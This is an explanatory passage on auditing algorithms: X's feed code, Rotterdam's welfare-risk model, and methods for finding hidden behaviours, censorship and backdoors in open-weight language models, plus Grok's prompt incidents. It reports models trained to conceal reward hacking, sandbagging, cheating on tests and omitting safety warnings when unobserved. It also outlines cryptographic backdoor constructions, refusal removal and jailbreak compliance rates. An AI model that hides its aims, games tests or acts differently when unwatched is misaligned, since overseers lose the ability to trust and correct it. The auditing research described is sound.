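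X had also begun to use its language model, Grok, to label posts as spam, violent, low quality or "slop". The code for the filters that remove labelled posts was public, but Grok's instructions and the definitions of the labels were not. One label recorded whether a post leaned left or right. According to a comment in the code, X used this label only for measurement, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this. They also found code that could log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user had seen. The logging was off by default, and they could not determine whether X had turned it on or what it did with the counts.

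Leftover code can mislead a reader too. The 2025 release included parts of the 2023 system that no longer ran, among them filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. These parts referred to 36 settings that the release did not define. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked which code still ran, they would have counted those settings as missing from the current feed. A less careful reader might have cited the unused filters to accuse X of suppressing its competitors.

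### The Grok-based releases of 2026

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system. Its ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) that X's engineers adapted from Grok-1. In the documentation, X (2026) announced that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Phoenix uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict fifteen possible reactions to each new post, including blocking the author. The code now tells a reader less, because preferences that engineers once wrote as rules are in the learned weights. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the release did little to help people understand the platform.

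X has since filled some of the gaps. In May it added "mini Phoenix", a trained model with only two layers that outsiders could run. On 13 August it published the filtering code and the working ranking weights, under which copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. X said the new codebase was 10 to 15 times the size of the last one, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*.

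The ranking weights answer one of Bekavac and Mayer's main questions, at least for the newer system. Mini Phoenix is less useful as evidence. It shows how the parts fit together, but a small model can rank posts differently from a large one, so a bias found in it might not exist in the live feed, and the live feed might have biases that Mini Phoenix lacks. Press accounts of the August release describe code, settings and ranking weights, but not the user behaviour data from which the full model learned.

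Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to release all of the company's code after a security review and to invite third parties to compare it with the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that some unnamed academics saw the August code before its release, but reading the code in advance does not show whether it matches the live system.

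The August release also came with a tool that may help users more than the code does. People who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing how the ranking system has affected their account and posts. X says it wants people to be able to find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to Social Media Today. To do that, users need to know what happened to particular posts, which the source code cannot show.

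### Measuring the feed from outside

Researchers have learned more about the feed's effects by experimenting on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 users in February 2023, a month before the first release of code. A browser extension collected the posts the algorithm chose for each user and the posts a chronological feed would have shown. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% showed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

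In a larger experiment, reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether the feed changes opinions. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. Nobody could have predicted this from the code, because it depended on how users responded.

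Outsiders can alter the ranking without the company's help. During the 2024 election campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, 2025). Moving hostile political posts down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount.

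None of these experiments required the source code, but they don't show why the algorithm makes the choices it does. The algorithm may promote conservative posts because someone at X wanted that, or because users reply to them more often. To tell which, an investigator would need the models and settings X was using at the time. Such measurements also go out of date quickly, and these may not hold for the current feed because all three studies predate Phoenix.

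The published code is useful for this kind of research. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* rebuilds the 2023 system to study why false posts spread, then tests the August 2026 ranking weights in that reconstruction. An experiment on live users could not easily isolate the effect of that change. But the paper's conclusions depend on how well the researchers' substitutes imitate the models that Twitter did not release.

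### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam released far more of a learned system, but to journalists, not the public. About 30,000 Rotterdam residents receive welfare benefits. In 2017 the city began using a model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of them to investigate. The model gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1 based on 315 variables, and each year the city called in the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores.

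The model was a set of 500 decision trees, not a neural network. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data, such as whether the person was a woman, and produced a number. The program combined the 500 numbers into the score. Training on past investigations set the tests, their order and the numbers, so the source code alone would not show whether being a woman raised or lowered anyone's score.

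Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain such a system and worked with the magazine WIRED on the results. It sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam first handed over the training code, the list of variables and its own evaluations. It released the trained model after months of negotiation and, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the prospect of a court case. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found that the file behind the charts still contained the actual data, without names, for 12,707 people.

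#### Running the model on altered people

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, explain how they tested the model in two ways. They first scored the real people in the data and compared groups, such as parents and non-parents. A gap between groups might have another cause, however, since parents also differ from non-parents in age and income. So they made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone in one copy was a parent and nobody in the other was, and ran both through the model. Any difference had to come from parenthood itself. They repeated this for the other variables:

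| Comparison | Real people | Same people, one trait altered |
|---|---|---|
| Parents in the high-risk group, relative to their share of the data | 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Failing the Dutch language requirement, compared with passing | Almost 2 times as likely to be high-risk | Over 1.5 times |
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |

Most of the parents' excess therefore came from other factors that tend to accompany parenthood. Being a woman raised the score, but other differences between the men and women in the data partly hid this effect. When the reporters changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall in the high-risk group.

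They also changed several traits in turn, beginning with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. The people at risk of investigation were those ranked above 27,000 out of 30,000:

| Change | Places gained | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 16,815 |
| Make him a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Add two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Make her newly single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Add trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

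A second series of changes turned the same man into an Arabic-speaking migrant who spoke little Dutch, shared a flat in a mostly migrant district and had a caseworker who doubted he would find work. His final rank was 28,746. The ranks are approximate because the reporters did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients and simulated them from the average and spread the city supplied. The effect of each change also depends on the traits already added, so the penalty for being a woman is not always 4,542 places.

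#### What the other files revealed

Reading the files also revealed other kinds of problems. The system stored any general comment a caseworker wrote about someone as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a comment saying the opposite. The city's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city had never run it. Officials said they had used similar tests and found such imbalances.

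The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Youth raised scores more than any other trait, so the model learned its strongest pattern from very few examples of young people. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients the city picked at random.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh. If random checks find a problem in 21 of 100 cases, a 50% improvement would find one in about 32. But the other 68 people would still have been investigated needlessly, and some investigations involved officials searching through laundry and counting toothbrushes.

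The data did not show which people had broken the rules, and the city refused to provide this. The reporters could show that the model gave women higher scores, but without that information they could not tell whether women broke the rules more often or the model was wrong about them more often. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even records of who broke the rules could mislead, because the city had investigated some groups more heavily than others.

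#### What the city did

In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model and warned in *gekleurde technologie* that its use of low literacy, which can be a proxy for ethnicity, could bias the results. The city stopped using the model late that year, without prompting from the journalists, but went on developing a replacement. It abandoned the replacement in 2023, and Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines* presents that decision as a result of its series, published that March. The timing fits, but in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government systems), the city says it did so because it could not rule out bias in an improved version.

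According to the same entry, the old model did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". In fact, the model did use age, and the city's own evaluations had ranked it as the most important variable. Without the files, a reader of the register would have had no reason to doubt this claim.

The people the model selected gained less from the disclosure. In a letter to the council, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city denied that it had wrongly labelled anyone a fraudster. It argued that the model only chose people for a routine interview, which staff conducted the same way for everyone, and announced no review of past cases. The argument has some merit, since a person made every final decision. But an interview can lead to a cut in benefits, and the model determined who faced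 that risk. The city did change how it oversees algorithms, although a later audit reported by Gemeente.nu found more than 60 potentially risky ones and judged internal supervision weak.

### Reading, running and data

The two cases make it possible to match findings with the material that produced them:

| Finding | What it took |
|---|---|
| X multiplied paying authors' scores in 2023 | Reading code |
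| One reply counted as much as 27 likes | Published settings |
| X's feed shifted users' political priorities | An experiment on the live feed |
| Rotterdam treated good and bad comments alike | Reading code and documents |
| Being a woman raised a person's risk score | Running the trained model on people's data |
| The model had seen almost no young people | Training data |
| Whether flagged groups broke rules more often | Outcome records, which the city withheld |

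Reading a model's list of variables can be enough to raise a suspicion of bias, but the list does not show which way each variable pushes the score. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who examined the model's categories could have identified its biases before the city put it into use, and the audit office's warning supports their argument. However, someone who saw that the model recorded people's languages might have expected it to penalise Turkish speakers, who were in fact less likely than average to be in the high-risk group.

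With the model file alone, the reporters could have scored invented people like the 30-year-old man. To measure how often the model flagged real groups, they also needed to know which traits occur together, but the charts the city had meant to send showed each variable separately. Their most important comparisons therefore relied on data the city sent by mistake. X would face the same difficulty if it released the full Phoenix model, because testing it realistically would require real users' reading and reply histories, which X could not publish without exposing those users.

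## Open-weight language models: what outsiders find with access to the weights

Rotterdam gave its welfare model to a few journalists after months of negotiation. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight language models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. Other companies keep their weights private and offer an API, an online service that takes in a user's text and returns the model's reply.

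Someone who has the weights can do four things that an ordinary API does not allow:

- Test the model in private and without limit. The owner of an API can see every query, charge for it and close the tester's account.
- Return to the same version. A company can replace the model behind its API at any time, but a downloaded file does not change, so other people can repeat a test years later.
- Retrain the model and see what the extra training brings out.
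- Read its activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes on the way to each word.

Outsiders need no permission for any of this. Companies can grant some of the same access without publishing their weights, but according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), outside auditors of unreleased models generally get only black-box access. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect or alter the model's internals.

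### Reading activations with the logit lens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes an activation, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through dozens of layers that each change the list a little. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights. This gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine which token it is likely to write next. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies that final step early:

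1. Run the model on a question and record the activation at a middle layer, at one position in the text.
2. Multiply it by the table that the model normally uses only after the last layer.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities.
4. List the most probable tokens.

Suppose a model has learned that its user is a woman, but its developer has trained it not to reveal this. In this invented example, the vocabulary has three tokens and each activation has two numbers. When the user asks the model what her gender is, the activation is (2, 0) at the middle layer and (2, 2) after the last one. To get a token's score, the model multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the token's row and adds the results. The row for "sorry" is (0.5, 2), so its score after the last layer is 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 5. A token's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity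 over all three tokens.

| Token | Row in the table | Middle layer: score | Probability | Last layer: score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1.5, 0 | 3 | 84% | 3 | 12% |
| he | 0, 0 | 0 | 4% | 0 | 1% |
| sorry | 0.5, 2 | 1 | 11% | 5 | 88% |

The model will probably write "sorry", but an auditor who looks at the middle layer sees "she". The later layers added a refusal without erasing the information.

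To find ideas that do not correspond to a single token, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a long list. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Auditing games

To test such tools, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues gave a model the aim of exploiting flaws in whatever scores its answers, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams who did not know the aim tried to find it, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

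Four attempts show that auditors can uncover such an aim, but they are too few to show which kind of access helped them succeed. Auditors also vary in skill, and nobody can replay a game after learning the answer. For these reasons, a follow-up project described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents. In another game, black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, which suggests that access can matter.

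Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents to compare tools on a larger scale. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

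| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, automated | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. "Automated" means a second model wrote many varied inputs for the tool. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

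Honesty steering shifts a model's activations in a direction that researchers have linked to honest answers. It did harm here because the steered models' answers often described faults the models did not have, which the agent then investigated. Other white-box tools were more useful. On models trained with documents and the weaker of the two concealment methods, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment method, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

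One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about laws regulating AI. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, which had picked out features about AI governance. It succeeded in 15 with automated prefilling, so in this case the internal evidence helped but was not needed.

The low rates are partly due to the limits of the investigator agent. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might have understood the clue, and because the 56 models are public, anyone can repeat the comparison with a stronger agent.

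These results do not show that auditors can do without the weights. Prefilling and text completion require control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat service does not offer. Anyone who runs the model themselves has that control, but a company could also give it to auditors while keeping the weights secret.

Cywiński and colleagues found a similar ranking with three simpler secrets. One model gave hints about a word without ever writing it, another followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and a third used the user's gender but denied knowing it. A small model then had to guess the secret. Prefilling and writing the user's side of the conversation led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but much less often for the word. White-box methods usually helped, but by less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct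 question without the secret appearing in its activations.

An earlier draft of that paper reported much better results for the white-box methods. The researchers had trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left unusually clear traces of the secret in the activations. This problem may also apply to the rest of this line of research, because a fault that arises somewhere in the training of a commercial model may leave fainter traces than one that a researcher planted in a single session.

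### Retraining a model, or reading its weights directly

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used retraining as an audit. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour, even if it appears only in rare circumstances, should pick it up more easily than one that does not. They measured this with a ratio:

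recovered behaviour = score after partial retraining ÷ score after full retraining

Researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model, for three behaviours: falsely reporting that it had run code, lashing out in anger, and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that produced the first behaviour but none that produced the other two. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false reports and 0.00 for the other two.

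Kane and colleagues also built five pairs of models, with a hidden behaviour in one model of each pair. One altered model left out safety warnings, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish the altered models from the normal ones, while partial retraining distinguished them in all five pairs. This is the best evidence so far that access beyond prompts can reveal something that prompts miss. But the auditor has to suspect the behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. They also point out that companies could adapt their retraining services to allow the test without releasing any weights.

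The most direct approach is to read the weights as a list of numbers, without running the model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems had to pick out a small language model that someone had poisoned. OpenAI's Astra flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs, and one poisoned by later retraining in seven. The systems could often identify the suspicious model, but not what was wrong with it. In one case, the poisoned model wrote gibberish after a trigger word, but the system examining it diagnosed a different problem.

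Queries may be enough to audit some systems. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an AI model with a calculator fully audited networks that make clinical predictions, just by sending them inputs. The paper concludes that a vendor would not have to disclose its weights for such an audit. But the auditor reported accidental quirks of training as faithfully as the faults the researchers had planted, so a person would still have to decide which findings mattered.

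### Political censorship in DeepSeek's models

Most of these experiments concern faults that researchers planted, but outsiders have also documented censorship by Chinese language models in products people use. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) set out to separate R1's political refusals from the safety refusals common to most models. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics was unsuitable because many were harmful requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the set.

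The researchers therefore gathered new questions from social media and from a language model, and threw out any that one of three other models treated as unsafe. They kept about 10,030 that R1 still censored. R1 answered 97.3% of these with a stock response favourable to China and refused the rest outright. In both cases it skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers.

Refusals are a poor measure of suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. Most of the suppression was in the wording of the answers, which tended to leave out terms about facts, transparency and governance.

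Censorship can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. The US government has an interest in such comparisons, but the academic tests found a similar pattern.

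Anyone could discover the censorship without the weights by typing a question into DeepSeek's app, but the weights helped to locate it. A company can censor a chatbot by training the model or by filtering its replies on the website, and a user of the website cannot tell which. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still censored its answers when they ran it themselves, so at least part of the censorship is in the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot make this distinction with closed models.

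A model might also give a false answer because it never learned the true one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this with 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that full answers should contain. Across ten attempts at each question, a small Qwen model produced 26% of the facts. After the researchers retrained it on general examples of honesty that did not mention the sensitive topics, it produced 73%, so the model must have contained the facts already.

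Because of R1's size, the researchers did not retrain it. They put examples of truthful answers on other subjects into the prompt, or used text completion. Both methods brought out many more true facts and reduced false statements, and neither required looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, which they tried on a Qwen model, gave no clear help.

The weights do not show who decided on R1's stock answers, or which stage of training produced them.

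### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

R1's censorship is easy to trigger. A developer who wanted to hide a behavior could hide it much better, and mathematicians have proved that for some networks no practical inspection would find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by changing an application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

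Their first result applies to any model that sorts inputs into two classes. The firm adds a component that reads part of each application as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce but anyone can check. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the decision. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the added component, because this construction does not disguise it.

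The second result covers people who can read everything. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which score an application x like this:

score = w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

The bank approves the loan if the score is positive. An honest trainer draws the numbers g and b at random and learns only the weights w. A dishonest one draws g and b from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an application shifts the value inside every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, three terms of -0.5, 0.2 and -0.4 add up to -0.7, so the bank refuses the loan. With the key they become 0.5, -0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7, and the bank approves it.

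Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, even one given all the weights and the training data, can tell the dishonest network from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe (a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions). They prove a similar result for another kind of one-layer network under a different assumption.

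Language models have dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them, whereas the hidden layer in these networks keeps the values the trainer first drew. The 2022 paper calls its result a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the cosine construction, which is that an attacker without the key can find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

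Their own theorem extends to deep networks, and no amount of computing power would reliably expose the backdoor. The theorem still requires the first layer to be random and fixed, and the later layers not to stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor also lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which could cause a false match.

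Most known attacks on language models work by adding poisoned examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these are easier to reconstruct if the attacker's secret rule enters only through the labels on the examples. The attacker installs the rule by teaching it to a model, so an auditor can learn it the same way. The auditor needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor. These examples may be hard to get, and the theorem does not show how to discover that a backdoor exists.

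None of these theorems makes ordinary faults undetectable. A planted backdoor stays hidden because its triggers almost never occur by chance. The rule in FST, by contrast, removed data from nearly a quarter of the laboratory's validation mixtures. If a fault affects one input in 100, the probability that 1,000 random tests all miss it is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester can recognise a wrong answer, which was difficult with likelihood ratios. For the networks the theorems cover, even an auditor who has read every weight cannot certify that the trainer left no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. The bank could supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm used them, similar to the proofs Kroll and colleagues recommended for government decisions.

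### Correcting a model after release

Open weights help most with discovering a fault and locating its cause, but correcting the fault is harder. A company that serves a model through an API can replace it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall or change the copies that people have already downloaded. Even New Jersey, which owned all of its breathalyzers, did not make a court-ordered repair for ten years.

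Users also alter their copies. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A derivative may or may not inherit a fault from the original model. Casademunt and colleagues excluded from their tests a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, because it gave false answers much less often than R1. They also cite a study that found that supposedly uncensored versions of models still refused political questions. The only way to find out whether a derivative has a fault is to test it, and many derivatives have no company that would answer for an error.

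Users of an open-weight model, however, can correct it without waiting for the developer. Independent groups have retrained R1 on factual answers to the questions it censored, or edited the weights most closely linked to censorship, and report that it kept most of its other abilities. They did not need DeepSeek to admit that anything was wrong. Defendants in New York could not correct FST this way, because the laboratory decided which version to run. People harmed by an open-weight model may be in the same position, since the bank or agency running the model chooses the version.

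Published weights also preserve evidence. If someone disputes a decision made two years ago with an open-weight model, an expert can run the same model again, provided the operator recorded the version and settings. If the operator used a model through an API, that version may no longer be available.

### The risk of misuse

People who can remove political censorship from a model because they have its weights can also remove its refusals to help with a crime. Getting a model without these refusals takes little skill, because other people share modified versions. For one test, Casademunt and colleagues downloaded Qwen models from which someone had already removed the tendency to refuse. A company that offers a model through an API can watch for abuse, close accounts and strengthen its safeguards, but a developer that has released its weights can do none of this for the copies in circulation.

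A model's safeguards can be weak even before anyone alters the weights. In NIST's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The gap is evidence about DeepSeek's safety training more than about openness, but anyone who keeps a copy of the open weights can continue to use the model with the same weakness.

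A developer can reduce the danger before release by leaving the most harmful material out of the training data. This is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because someone would have to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than just remove a safeguard. But the model may lose some legitimate abilities, since defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Defenders of open release can reasonably reply that closed models also comply with some malicious requests, and that an open model should be judged by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking weaker at cyber tasks than leading American models, including some older ones, although it was an advance on earlier open-weight models. This argument loses force as open models improve, and it is weakest for abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

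A stronger reply is that companies could give selected auditors nearly everything the experiments above required: fixed versions, control over the raw text, retraining and activations. That would avoid most of the risk of misuse. But the company would then choose the auditors and set their terms, and the experts who reviewed TrueAllele and STRmix could not freely report what they saw. The researchers who documented R1's censorship published their prompts and findings without having to sign an agreement.

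## Published prompts and training records

People write instructions and settings that determine how a language model behaves, although they do not write its weights. The company running a model usually gives it a system prompt, which consists of instructions in ordinary language that come before the user's message and that the user does not normally see. Earlier, the company's engineers wrote the training settings, including what the model would be rewarded or penalized for. Both texts are tiny compared with the weights, and a single line in either can cause a fault.

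### Grok's instructions in 2025

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, in a statement quoted at length in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company described the new instruction only as directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process and that the company had blamed another unauthorised change for an incident in February.

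xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, the site where ProPublica had posted FST's code. GitHub keeps a history, so a reader can see which lines a company added or removed and when.

That history was useful within two months. Over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, recounts how Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Outsiders could point to the new line as a likely cause without the company's help.

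xAI's own explanation was somewhat different. It traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code "upstream" of the bot, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The update had slipped outdated instructions into the prompt, which led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering even when they were extremist, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. The company removed the old code and apologised.

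The cause could therefore have been the new instruction, which anyone could read, or the old ones, which xAI had restored by mistake. To tell which, a tester would give the same version of Grok the same posts under four conditions: with neither set of instructions, with each alone, and with both. Until xAI explained what had happened, outsiders had the text for only the two conditions that left out the old instructions.

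### What the prompts explained

Tests by the New York Times provide better evidence of the prompt's influence than the timing of one outburst. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to be politically incorrect, and it answered one of the newspaper's questions by saying that the left had been associated with more violence since 2016. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The prompt evidently changed many of Grok's answers but did not override everything the model had learned.

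xAI and its owner, Musk, also disagreed about how much the prompt explained. The company blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). Both can be right, because an instruction to be politically incorrect does not mention Hitler, and a model with different weights might have followed it without praising him.

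Grok 4, which xAI launched days after the antisemitic posts, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its published prompt contained no instruction to do this and included one to use sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the most likely explanation was that the model had learned who built it and who owned the company.

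xAI gave much the same account in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. When a user asked for its surname, it searched for that too, and found a meme about the July posts in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The company changed the prompt, and readers could see the repair on GitHub, where a new line required Grok's responses to come from its own independent analysis.

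Grok's published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, which counted against the suspicion that someone at xAI had ordered it to do so. But a missing instruction is good evidence only if the published text is complete.

### Whether the published text was the running text

xAI's published prompt history was not always complete. One of the instructions xAI blamed for the July posts described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history for this instruction and did not find it. He noted that xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended that it publish them automatically whenever it deployed a new one.

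Automatic publication would help, but it might not have caught the July fault. The listing of xAI's repository shows that the prompts are Jinja templates, which have gaps and conditions. Other code decides what to insert when a user writes to the bot, and a fault in that code could change what the model receives without changing the published template. A better record would be the complete text the model received before a disputed reply. xAI could give that text to anyone harmed by the reply, much as X now lets users download a file about how its ranking system has treated their posts.

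Outsiders can check a published prompt by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions, which xAI says it deliberately does not prevent. If many separate conversations produce the same wording, the text is probably genuine, because invented text would vary, but it may still be incomplete. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says the model is available both in the company's consumer app and through an API, so a tester could also give the API version the published prompt and compare its answers with the app's. Consistent differences would be a reason to suspect an unpublished instruction, although differences in search results or model version could also cause them.

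Prompts also become public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the prompts for several personas, including a therapist and one that xAI had explicitly instructed to convince users of conspiracy theories. Such a leak is in one respect better evidence than a published prompt, because the text comes from the live website and nobody selected it for readers.

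### The training error in Google's Gemini report

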